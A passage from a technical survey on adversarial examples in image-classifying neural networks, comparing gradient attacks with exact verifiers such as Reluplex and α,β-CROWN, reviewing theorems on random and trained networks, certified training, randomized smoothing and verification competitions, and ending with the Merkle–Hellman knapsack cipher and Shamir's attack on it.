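The individual cases are less reassuring, because in many of them the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. Suppose an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.10 when the nearest is at 0.065. Anyone who uses this attack to test the network at radius 0.08 will wrongly conclude that it is robust there. Random restarts did not help much. When the team instead took a small step from the image towards the ground-truth example and ran gradient descent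 from there, it converged to the right answer, so the original attack had been converging to the wrong local minimum. If the attack did badly for one wrong label, it often did badly for others on the same image. On the adversarially trained network, the ground-truth examples for the digit 9 were 21% to 47% closer than the attack's.

Reluplex tended to run out of time on images where the attack had to go further. On the network with ordinary training, the attack's average distance was 0.042 for the 38 experiments that Reluplex finished and about 0.078, by arithmetic from the published averages, for the 52 it did not. In those 52, Reluplex had improved on the attack by only about 2% when time ran out. It had completed little of the search by then, so the small improvement is not evidence that the attack was nearly optimal.

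Exact answers are also useful for testing a defence. In the 35 experiments where Reluplex finished on both networks, adversarial training increased the average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Because these distances are exact, no future attack can change that figure for those images and networks.

#### UG100

Marro and Lombardi made the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale, partly to see whether heuristic attacks could replace exact ones in Counter-Attack. They used about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained nine networks, using three designs with between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters and training each design in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD, and a variant of adversarial training that also makes the network easier to verify.

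"Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification" tests seven methods on every image: PGD, five other published attacks, and random noise. It keeps the closest adversarial example that any of them found, then uses MIPVerify, an exact solver, to find the true ℓ∞ distance to the nearest one. The experiments took about 45,000 core-hours, a little over one core-hour for each pair of image and network. The paper also releases the adversarial examples as a dataset, UG100, which others can use to measure how far a new attack falls short of the optimum.

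| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Images after removing solver crashes | 2,241 | 2,269 |
| Accuracy with ordinary training | 90–96% | 48–56% |
| Average overestimate of the distance, strong attack settings | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Average overestimate, faster settings | 4.65% | 2.04% |
| Cases within 1/255 of the exact distance, strong settings | 79.81% | 98.40% |
| Cases left out because the solver did not finish | 11.95% | 16.30% |

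An error of a few per cent in the distance changes few robustness verdicts. A test at radius 0.1 with attacks that overestimate the distance by 4% misses only the images whose nearest adversarial example lies between about 0.096 and 0.1 away. The faster settings did about as well as the strong ones and took only about eight hours on one desktop computer. On these networks, then, an attacker with modest computing power could closely approximate the solution to a problem that is NP-hard in general.

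The last row of the table shows the main weakness of the evidence. Marro and Lombardi left out the cases where the solver had not found the exact distance, and the attacks may also do worst in these cases. If the attacks overestimated the distance by 30% in the missing cases, the average overestimate across all cases would be about 7% for both datasets. That would still be a good result for attackers, but 30% is a guess, and the study gives no upper limit on the error. A solver that stops early still provides a lower bound on the distance, so one could compare the attacks' distances with those bounds and report the largest possible error.

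The networks are also small, and their accuracy on CIFAR-10 is low, at about 50% with ordinary training and 32–37% with the training variant that makes verification easier. Marro and Lombardi warn that the results may not hold for other data or other kinds of defended network.

The same measurements help a defender who needs only an estimate. A linear fit between the attacks' distances and the exact ones explained 99.2% of the variance on MNIST and 99.7% on CIFAR-10, so a defender could correct for the overestimate. Marro and Lombardi recommend heuristic attacks to defenders partly for this reason. The correction does not help a defender who wants a proof, because the corrected estimate could still be far off for any particular image.

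### Attacked and certified accuracy on larger networks

When a network is too large for an exact solver, researchers use two figures to bound its robust accuracy. The upper bound is accuracy under attack, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under every attack tried so far. The lower bound is certified accuracy, the share that it classifies correctly and for which someone has a certificate. For example, Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks in 2017, which is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

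Suppose that 60 images out of 100 survive every attack and 35 of those have certificates. Each of the other 25 either has an adversarial example that the attacks missed or is robust but lacks a certificate. The size of this gap cannot show whether the attacks or the certificates are at fault. The gap is also poor evidence of hardness, because a loose relaxation would produce one even on networks that a better method could verify quickly. Marro and Lombardi avoided bounds of this kind because both the upper and the lower bound could be arbitrarily far from the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

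Published figures are also hard to compare because people train some networks to resist attacks and others to be easy to certify. The best result under attack and the best certified result therefore often come from different networks, in which case they don't give upper and lower bounds on the robustness of either one.

On small networks, the certificates appear to be less accurate than the attacks. Weng and colleagues' certified radii were too small by a factor of two to three, whereas the attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example by roughly 2% to 12% on average. If larger networks behave the same way, most undecided images are robust and the attackers' figure is nearly right. But this evidence comes from networks with at most about 80,000 parameters and excludes images on which the solvers ran out of time.

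### Why one step is enough on a random network

The success of gradient attacks needs an explanation, and networks with random weights are the easiest place to look for one. Consider a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of k ReLUs and a single output, whose sign gives the class:

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x)

Each aᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and every entry of every wᵢ is an independent standard Gaussian. The input has Euclidean length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1.

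A typical output has size √(d/2). Each wᵢ · x is Gaussian with variance d, and the ReLU replaces its negative values with 0, so the mean square after the ReLU is d/2. The random signs aᵢ make the products of different terms average to 0, so the mean square of f(x) is also d/2.

The gradient is (1/√k) times the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the active ReLUs. About half the ReLUs are active and each wᵢ has a squared length of about d, so the gradient also has a length of about √(d/2).

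If the gradient stays nearly constant, a step of length s against it lowers the output by s times the gradient's length. The step that brings the output to zero therefore has length

|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖ ≈ √(d/2) / √(d/2) = 1

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 numbers, so the output and the gradient both have a typical size of about 39, while the input has a length of about 55. A step of length about 1 along the gradient, in the direction that shrinks the output, therefore brings the output close to zero, and a slightly longer step flips its sign and changes the class. That step is about 2% of the input's length. Multiplying all the weights wᵢ by a constant doesn't affect this result, because the output and the gradient change by the same factor.

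In a ReLU network without constant terms, f(x) equals the inner product of ∇f(x) and x. When the weights are random, the gradient points in a nearly random direction, and in high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given input. The output is therefore small compared with how steeply it can change.

The calculation depends on the gradient staying nearly constant along the step. A step of length 1 at right angles to the input rotates the input by about 1/55 of a radian. If the step is chosen before the weights are drawn, each ReLU switches state with probability equal to that angle divided by π, or about 0.6%. But an attacker chooses the step after seeing the weights, so a proof has to bound how much the gradient changes for every short step at once. Most of the work in the published proofs goes into this bound.

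#### What the theorems assume

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first result of this kind for Euclidean distance. For a ReLU network with random weights and fixed depth, in which each layer is much narrower than the one before, they fix an input x of dimension d and follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With probability approaching 1 as d grows, this flips the sign of the output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The proof shows that the gradient's length stays above a fixed constant along the way. Only a few ReLUs switch off in a small ball around the input, and because the layers narrow so quickly, the remaining weights are enough to maintain that length. The output starts out small, so gradient flow soon takes it through zero.

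Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example when a random network has one hidden layer. Their theorem for ReLU networks requires a width between about d·log²d and about exp(d^0.24), where d is the input dimension. They also ran experiments on random networks, using 100 networks and 100 inputs for each size. With one hidden layer, and both d and the width above 50, a single step changed the class every time. The same happened in networks with up to six hidden layers, though the deeper ones needed larger d and width.

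For networks of realistic size, the experiments are more informative than the theorem. With its unspecified constants set to 1, the theorem requires more than about 200,000 ReLUs but fewer than about 1,000 for an input of 3,072 numbers, which is impossible. The theorem describes what happens as d grows without limit, and the effect evidently appears at much smaller d than the proof can guarantee.

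*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) studies deeper networks. The depth can be any constant, and the layers can have very different widths as long as each width is at most a polynomial in the others. The paper attributes the adversarial examples to such networks computing functions very close to linear ones. It also shows that depth has to be limited. If depth grows polynomially with d, there are random networks that, with a probability that doesn't shrink as d grows, compute almost the same output for every input. Such a network has no adversarial examples, but it is useless, like a network whose weights are all zero.

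Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, solved an open problem posed by Bubeck and colleagues by removing the upper limit on width. Their theorem also covers many activation functions besides the ReLU. They achieved this by showing that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, the only direction the attack uses, rather than throughout a ball around the input.

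Montanari and Wu also explain why these theorems matter for computation. An older line of argument uses isoperimetry, the fact that in high dimensions almost every point of a sphere lies close to the boundary of any sizeable region. If a classifier divides the sphere into two sizeable classes, nearly every input therefore has an adversarial example nearby. This explains why adversarial examples exist but not why they are easy to find, since the search could in principle be very hard. The theorems about gradient steps rule this out for random networks.

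In terms of average-case complexity, attack is easy on average for these distributions of networks, at radii a little above ‖x‖/√d, despite being NP-hard in the worst case. It turns out that the defender's question is easy there too. Bartlett and colleagues start from the inequality

|f(x + u) − f(x) − u · ∇f(x)| ≤ ‖u‖ · (largest change in the gradient within distance ‖u‖ of x)

When the gradient barely changes, the right-hand side is tiny, and no u shorter than about |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ can flip the sign. The attacker's single step is therefore close to the shortest one possible. With high probability, the attacker and defender can both determine whether an adversarial example exists by comparing this ratio with the radius, unless the two are very close. The defender still doesn't have a certificate, because the argument holds for most random networks and she needs a proof for her own. Montanari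 and Wu's weaker condition supports only the claim that the attacker's step works, not that it is close to the shortest, since a network that is nearly linear along the gradient might still change abruptly in some other direction.

### Networks after training

Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks stay nearly linear after training moves the weights away from their random starting values. Mądry and colleagues' measurements suggest that their trained networks did not, at least over the whole ball. Some of the adversarial perturbations they found pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and as the radius grew, the perturbations became less related to its direction. Networks trained to resist one-step attacks also remain vulnerable to attacks with several steps, which would be hard to explain if one step were always nearly optimal.

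In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of depth 2 to 8 to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. They scaled 1,000 images to a length of 28 and used gradient descent to look for adversarial examples near each one. For most images they found one within a distance of a few units. This agrees with the theory for random weights but doesn't show that the same mechanism produces adversarial examples in trained networks.

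Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, replaced the assumption of random weights with a known result about where training ends up. The result concerns two-layer ReLU networks, two classes labelled +1 and −1, and gradient flow on either of two standard losses, the logistic and the exponential. Once the training loss is low enough that every training example is classified correctly, the weights keep growing and their direction settles. It settles on a direction that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions, known as the KKT conditions, of this problem:

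minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example (xᵢ, yᵢ)

Training therefore favours small weights that still separate the classes by a fixed margin. A large margin makes a linear classifier robust, but Vardi and colleagues proved that this does not carry over to neural networks when the training examples are nearly perpendicular to one another. In their setting there is a robust network, in which an attacker has to move an example by a distance of order √d to change its class. With m training examples, divided fairly evenly between the classes, a change of order √(d/m) is enough in every network that satisfies the KKT conditions.

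A simple linear classifier shows where the fragility comes from. Suppose the data form k clusters, and cluster j has centre μⱼ and label yⱼ. The centres have length √d and are perpendicular to one another.

- A robust network can use one ReLU per cluster. Near any input only one ReLU is active, so the gradient has a length of order 1/√d while the output is about 1. The attacker has to move a distance of order √d.
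- The linear classifier with weights (1/d) · Σ yⱼμⱼ also gives an output of about 1 in absolute value on each cluster. But its gradient contains all k centres and has length √(k/d), so the attacker only has to move about √(d/k).

The linear classifier is more fragile by a factor of about √k because it responds to every cluster at every input. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved that ordinary training of two-layer ReLU networks produces the same kind of sensitivity. Their theorem covers new inputs from the same clusters, whereas Vardi and colleagues had covered only training examples. It also allows training sets much larger than d. Whatever their width, the trained networks classify new inputs well but are fragile.

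In both papers, adding or subtracting a single vector, depending on the class, changes the network's label for nearly every input the theorem covers. The vector is a multiple of the sum of the training examples or cluster centres, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). It depends on the data, not the particular network, so an attacker who knows the data would have to choose little more than the vector's length. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found that the same vector also changes the network's labels for almost all training examples when the dataset is much larger than their theorem allows.

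The assumptions are demanding, though. Frei and colleagues require that the clusters be few and well separated relative to the dimension. For d = 3,072 and perpendicular centres of length 55, their condition allows at most nine clusters if the points in each lie within a distance of about 1 from its centre. If that distance grows to the length of the centres, it allows none. Like the theorems about random weights, this one applies to very high dimensions. Both papers also cover only two-layer networks and assume that training continues, in infinitely small steps, until the loss approaches zero.

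Daniely and Schacham conjectured that a version of their theorem holds for convolutional networks, the standard design for images, which scan the whole picture with the same small filter. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies this case. It cites a 2025 paper in which Daniely uses isoperimetric inequalities to show that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples. As Montanari and Wu observed of earlier isoperimetric arguments, a proof that adversarial examples exist does not by itself explain why attackers find them so easily.

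#### Adversarial training

None of the theorems described here about random or trained networks covers adversarially trained ones. Random weights describe a network even less accurately after adversarial training than after ordinary training, because adversarial training aims to remove the sensitivity that the random-weight theorems establish. The results on trained networks rely on a fact about ordinary losses, whereas adversarial training uses a worst-case loss, which changes the problem that the weights end up solving. Vardi and colleagues and Frei and colleagues prove that robust networks exist in their settings and that ordinary training does not find them, but these proofs do not settle whether adversarial training would.

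In 2021, Bubeck and colleagues noted that training against multi-step attacks makes networks more robust than training against one-step attacks does, and said that explaining this theoretically was a challenge.

A useful theorem about adversarially trained networks would also need a different conclusion from the existing ones, which show that nearly every input has an adversarial example within a short distance. That cannot be true of a network that is robust at many inputs. The theorem should show that gradient attacks succeed at most of the inputs where an adversarial example exists, so that a failed attack is good evidence of robustness. UG100 comes closest to testing this, though only on small networks, because two of its three training methods were adversarial and the distances found by the attacks were close to the exact ones in every setting.

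## Exact verifiers on networks that people have trained

The exact distances in those comparisons came from programs that solve an NP-hard problem, and the programs often finished on small networks. Katz and colleagues, who built one of the first such programs, had expected this despite their own hardness theorem. Their expectation is the main evidence against the charge of a double standard, because they were discounting the hardness of the defender's problem. They then measured how their program performed.

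### Reluplex

Their test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype consisted of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict".

The program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method for linear programs. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, temporarily allows their values to be inconsistent, and then corrects the inconsistencies one at a time. If the same ReLU needs five corrections, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with that ReLU active and one with it inactive. Each split narrows the possible values of other variables, which often determines whether other ReLUs are active. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs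 was often enough to determine the states of all the rest.

General-purpose solvers did worse than Reluplex on eight simple problems about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. Two of the other solvers solved none, two solved two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Gurobi was quick when it didn't need to split into cases and ran out of time whenever it did.

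Katz and colleagues then checked ten safety properties, some on a single network and some on most of the 45, which gave 171 cases. Reluplex proved the property in 130 cases, found a violation in 36 and ran out of time in 5. The finished cases took about ten days of computing in total. One violation confirmed a fault that simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

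Reluplex searched far less than it would have in the worst case. For the slowest property, the deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47. A full search tree of that depth would have 2⁴⁷ (about 10¹⁴) branches, but Reluplex made only about 37,000 splits per network.

### Branch and bound

Later verifiers apply the same idea using branch and bound. They first compute a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each ReLU's input over the whole ball. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always active, and if u is at most 0, it is always inactive. Only the remaining ReLUs, called unstable, can change state inside the ball and might need a split.

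Suppose 280 of a network's 300 ReLUs are stable, meaning that each stays active or stays inactive throughout the ball of inputs being checked. Of the network's 2³⁰⁰ patterns of states, at most 2²⁰, about a million, can occur inside the ball. At one millisecond per pattern, checking them all would take about 17 minutes. The exponent in the worst-case running time is therefore the number of unstable ReLUs, which depends on the ball as well as the network. For one input that Katz and colleagues tested, proving local robustness took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and about four hours at radius 0.1.

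A verifier can usually avoid checking even those patterns. Take a network with one input x, which the attacker can move anywhere between −1 and 1. The network keeps its answer as long as the margin

m(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(x) + 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

is positive. The smallest margin is 0.1, at x = 0.5, so the network is robust. Both ReLUs are unstable. The verifier replaces each of them with straight lines:

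αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The left-hand inequality is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1. Using the upper line for the first ReLU and the lower line for the second gives

m(x) ≥ 0.6 − (x + 1)/2 + 2α(x − 0.5)

With α = 0 the lowest value on the right is −0.4, and with α = 1 it is −2.4. The best choice is α = 1/4, which gives −0.15. This is still negative, so the result is inconclusive.

The verifier now splits on the first ReLU. If it is inactive, x is at most 0, both ReLUs output 0, and the margin is 0.6. If it is active, ReLU(x) is exactly x, and choosing α = 1/2 gives a margin of at least 0.1. The margin is positive in both cases, so the verifier has a certificate without splitting on the second ReLU.

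α,β-CROWN, the strongest program of this kind, does the same on a large scale. The α in its name refers to these slopes, which it improves by gradient ascent. The β refers to further parameters that let the bounds take account of earlier splits. The calculations consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so graphics processors can handle many branches at once. Defenders thus rely on gradient search too, but for them a poor result is harmless, because every permitted slope gives a valid bound.

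### The verification competitions

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020. α,β-CROWN won in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Its developers report that a step they had added to discard parts of the search early cut the running time by more than half on some proofs about control systems.

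α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94% (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). An instance counts as solved when a program proves the property or finds an input that violates it. Almost a third of the instances come from one set of very small networks that classify sentences. α,β-CROWN solved all of these and 91% of the rest. The second-placed program solved 3,108. Its developers had built it in two months, mostly with an AI coding assistant.

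The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the other sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Proofs | Violations found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Networks that encode 3SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| VGG-16, for photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
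| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign networks with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Three programs each solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Some of these instances took the early verifiers days, and others they never finished. Some of the improvement comes from nine years of hardware advances.

We can infer little about typical images from these shares, because the people who propose each set choose the instances. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that simple bounds could settle, so the success rate on unselected images would be higher. For the transformers, they also removed images on which PGD found an adversarial example in 1,000 restarts. The 77 unsolved transformer cases are therefore either robust or have adversarial examples that a strong gradient attack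 missed.

#### Simple attacks and simple proofs

The 2026 competition included a deliberately basic program called SuperSimple, which runs PGD and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. By this measure, methods that use little compute help attackers much more than defenders.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, though. The selection of instances had already removed many that simple bounds could prove, and SuperSimple solved nothing in eight of the 24 sets, perhaps because it could not run some of them. It also gave 14 wrong or unsupported answers on the 3SAT networks.

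Another set in the competition, SoundnessBench, shows the limits of the low-compute attack. Some of its instances were built around violations that PGD was unlikely to find. SuperSimple found none of them, whereas α,β-CROWN found 45. The networks were synthetic, though, and the violations were hidden on purpose.

### Where exact verification still fails

The best evidence about current limits comes from networks that researchers trained to be certifiable. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 runs, about 5%, and those runs alone would take about 35 days on one machine.

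| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

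At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the wide network's certified accuracy is 5.8 percentage points lower than the other network's, but α,β-CROWN timed out on 7.8 percentage points more of the images for the wide network. If most of the undecided images are robust, the wide network is the more robust of the two and looks worse only because of the verifier's limits. Kaulen calls exact verification a major bottleneck for further progress in this field, citing the running times rather than NP-hardness.

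Size alone does not explain the failures. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances of the VGG-16 network, which has 138 million parameters, though in some of them the attacker can change only one pixel. It failed on more than a third of the transformer instances, although the transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters. The transformers combine several kinds of nonlinear function, each of which needs its own relaxation. Among the certifiable networks, wider ones had more timeouts at the two small radii, but width made no difference at 8/255.

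The failures also don't come from networks that resemble the ones in hardness proofs. Four programs solved all 100 instances that encode 3SAT formulas. These networks have the structure that makes verification NP-hard, but their formulas have at most 100 variables, and the theorem is about how the work grows as formulas get larger. Defeating these verifiers with such networks would require larger formulas, chosen more carefully than random ones.

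The number of unstable ReLUs, and how loose the bounds on them are, fits the evidence better than either explanation. A tool called ReluSplitter tests this directly by rewriting a network to have more unstable ReLUs while computing exactly the same function. α,β-CROWN still solved all 120 rewritten instances, but the next two programs solved 90% and two others solved 78% and 68%. The difficulty of verification therefore depends partly on how a network represents a function, whereas the rewriting makes no difference to an attacker who only queries the network.

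Once a verifier has to split often, extra time helps little. If each further level of splitting doubles the work, a time limit ten times as long allows only about three more levels. The hardness theorem would lead one to expect this kind of exponential growth, but loose relaxations could be the cause instead, as they could be for the gap between attacked and certified accuracy.

### Choosing a network that is easy to verify

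The theorem covers all networks, but a defender who trains her own needs to verify only that one. She can therefore look for a network that is both useful and easy to verify, while an attacker has to work with whichever one she chooses.

One way to make a network easier to verify is to add a training penalty for unstable ReLUs, those whose limits l and u lie on opposite sides of zero. The trained network then has fewer of them, so a verifier has fewer splits to consider. Marro and Lombardi's easier-to-verify networks were less accurate than their ordinary ones, partly because they were also trained adversarially.

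Certified training goes further and makes the bounds part of the loss. The usual choice is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, one layer at a time. The limits are loose but quick to compute, and training adjusts the weights until even these loose limits rule out a wrong class for many images. Kaulen's six networks were trained with a method that combines the IBP loss with the loss under attack.

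The loss of accuracy is large. At radius 8/255 the two CIFAR-10 networks classify about 57% of images correctly and have certificates for about 35%, whereas ordinary training reaches well over 90% accuracy. At 2/255 the accuracy is about 84%, but more images are left undecided. The hardness theorem does not explain the loss of accuracy, because it does not rule out accurate networks that are easy to verify.

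#### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing ReLUs altogether. The system makes many copies of an input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and runs the network on all of them. Its answer is the most common class. Suppose that, under the noise, the leading class has probability at least p₁ and every other class at most p₂. Then no change to the input shorter than

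r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

in Euclidean distance can alter the system's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.32, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. If an attacker spread a change of that length evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, each number would move by about 1.5 of the 255 brightness levels.

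The system has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, which limits the radius. If 100 noisy copies all receive the same class, p₁ is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.5σ. With 100,000 unanimous copies, which take a thousand times as much computation, the radius is 3.8σ, about 2.5 times as large.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position*, a paper on how much security certificates provide, that smoothing works with almost any network and that its samples can run in parallel. Bound propagation restricts the choice of network and becomes infeasible for complex ones. But smoothing's guarantee has a small probability of being wrong, and it applies to the smoothed system, not to the network inside it. The network also has to recognise images through the noise. A larger σ allows larger radii but hides more detail, which lowers accuracy.

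### What a certificate leaves open

#### Arithmetic

Most verifiers model networks in real-number arithmetic, but computers run them in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0 instead of 1. Two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can produce slightly different outputs, which can change the network's answer if the two best classes have nearly equal scores. A certificate with a large enough margin still holds despite these differences, but one with a very small margin may not hold for the deployed network.

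The verifiers also round numbers as they calculate. Reluplex checked its accumulated error after every 5,000 steps of a certain kind and restored its equations if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Katz and colleagues suggested in 2017 that verifiers should produce proofs that another program can check, and the competition's organisers still list this as a long-term goal.

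Rounding also affects what counts as an attack. Earlier competitions accepted attacks that exceeded the stated limits by a small tolerance, which made the ball slightly larger. One program could therefore correctly prove that a network was robust while another correctly found an adversarial example just outside the stated ball. Since 2026 the input has to satisfy the limits exactly. If the output satisfies its condition only to within 10⁻⁴, the program still gets full points, but its answer does not count against another program's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference computation also rounds, so borderline cases have no definitive answer.

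Verifiers can also make mistakes, and the competition catches a false proof only if another program finds a violation. One program, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer instances, while no other program claimed more than 123. The people who proposed this set warn that it may not expose false proofs, because they removed most images with adversarial examples. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other sets.

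#### Security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates "may provide more security theater than actual security". A certificate doesn't show that the predicted class is correct or that nobody has already altered the input. An adversarial example can have its own certificate, which then applies to a wrong answer.

This objection is weaker when the attacker has a known limit. Suppose the network classifies x correctly, and an attacker moves it by at most ε to x′, which the network misclassifies. As with Counter-Attack, x′ then cannot have a certificate of radius ε, because x is within ε of it and has a different class. A system that accepts only inputs certified at radius ε or more will reject x′. If the system accepts smaller certificates or the attacker can move further than ε, x′ may pass. An input that the network misclassified from the start may pass without any attack. Cullen and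 colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker who stays within the certified radius, but doubt that people who deploy these systems will remember this condition.

They also warn that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who sees a radius of 0.05 knows there is nothing to find within that distance and can start searching further out. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This precaution does little against an attacker who has the network's weights, because that attacker can compute the certificates.

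A certificate also covers only the changes that someone has specified. The usual specifications limit how much each pixel can change, so they don't cover rotating or shifting the picture, which can alter many pixels by a large amount. Verifiers can handle some of these changes if someone expresses them as limits on the input. One set in the 2026 competition concerns camera movements in indoor scenes, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 instances, but the movements are tiny, with shifts on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

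## Defences that counted on the attacker's problem being hard

A certificate guarantees that no adversarial example exists within its radius. A defender could instead accept that adversarial examples exist and rely on attackers being unable to find them. Public-key cryptography relies on a similar difficulty, since anyone with unlimited computing power could recover the message. In the 1970s some cryptographers tried to base that difficulty on an NP-hard problem, and the outcome shaped what the field now accepts as evidence of security.

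### The Merkle–Hellman cipher

The cipher that Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published in 1978 uses the subset-sum problem, also called the knapsack problem, which is to find numbers in a list of whole numbers that add up to a given total. The problem is NP-complete. Odlyzko, in *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems*, says the fastest known method for the general problem takes about 2^(n/2) steps for a list of n numbers, or about 10¹⁵ steps when n is 100.

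In a public-key cipher, the receiver publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt and keeps another for decrypting. Here the public key is a list of numbers. To send a message made of 0s and 1s, the sender adds up the numbers at the positions where the message has a 1 and transmits the total. An eavesdropper has to solve a subset-sum problem to recover the message. The receiver does too, so her list needs a hidden property that makes the problem easy for her.

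The property that Merkle and Hellman chose was a private list in which each number exceeds the sum of all the numbers before it, such as

(2, 3, 7, 14, 30)

The receiver also picks a modulus larger than the sum of the list, here 61, and a multiplier that shares no factor with it, here 17. She multiplies each private number by 17 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 61, which gives the public list

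(34, 51, 58, 55, 22)

(The full cipher also shuffles the list.) The message 10110 selects the first, third and fourth numbers and encrypts to 34 + 58 + 55 = 147. Multiplying by 18 undoes the multiplication by 17, because 17 × 18 = 306 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 61. The receiver computes 147 × 18 = 2646, which leaves a remainder of 23, and works down her private list. She skips 30 because it is too large. She needs 14, because the smaller numbers add up to only 12. That leaves 9, which requires 7 and then 2. Since 23 = 2 + 7 + 14, the message is 10110.

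Shamir (1984), in *A polynomial-time algorithm for breaking the basic Merkle-Hellman cryptosystem*, published an attack that he had announced in 1982. It exploits a trace that the private list leaves in the public one. Multiplying 34 by 18 gives 612, which is 10 × 61 + 2. Dividing by 34 × 61 gives

18/61 − 10/34 = 2/(34 × 61)

The right-hand side is small, so 10/34 is close to 18/61. Likewise, every public number a has a whole number k for which k/a is close to 18/61.

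| Public number a | Multiple k | k/a |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 10 | 0.2941 |
| 51 | 15 | 0.2941 |
| 58 | 17 | 0.2931 |
| 55 | 16 | 0.2909 |
| 22 | 6 | 0.2727 |

The secret ratio 18/61 is 0.2951. An attacker knows only the first column, but in a key of realistic size the fractions for the five smallest private numbers are so close together that usually only one choice of multiples fits. Shamir realised that an algorithm by Hendrik Lenstra finds those multiples in polynomial time.

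The attacker doesn't need to recover 18 and 61. In this example, any ratio between 5/17 and 13/44 yields a working key. With 23/78, the attacker multiplies the public numbers by 23 and keeps the remainders after division by 78. This gives (2, 3, 8, 17, 38), which also has the hidden property. The same operation turns the ciphertext 147 into 27, which is 2 + 8 + 17, so the attacker reads 10110.

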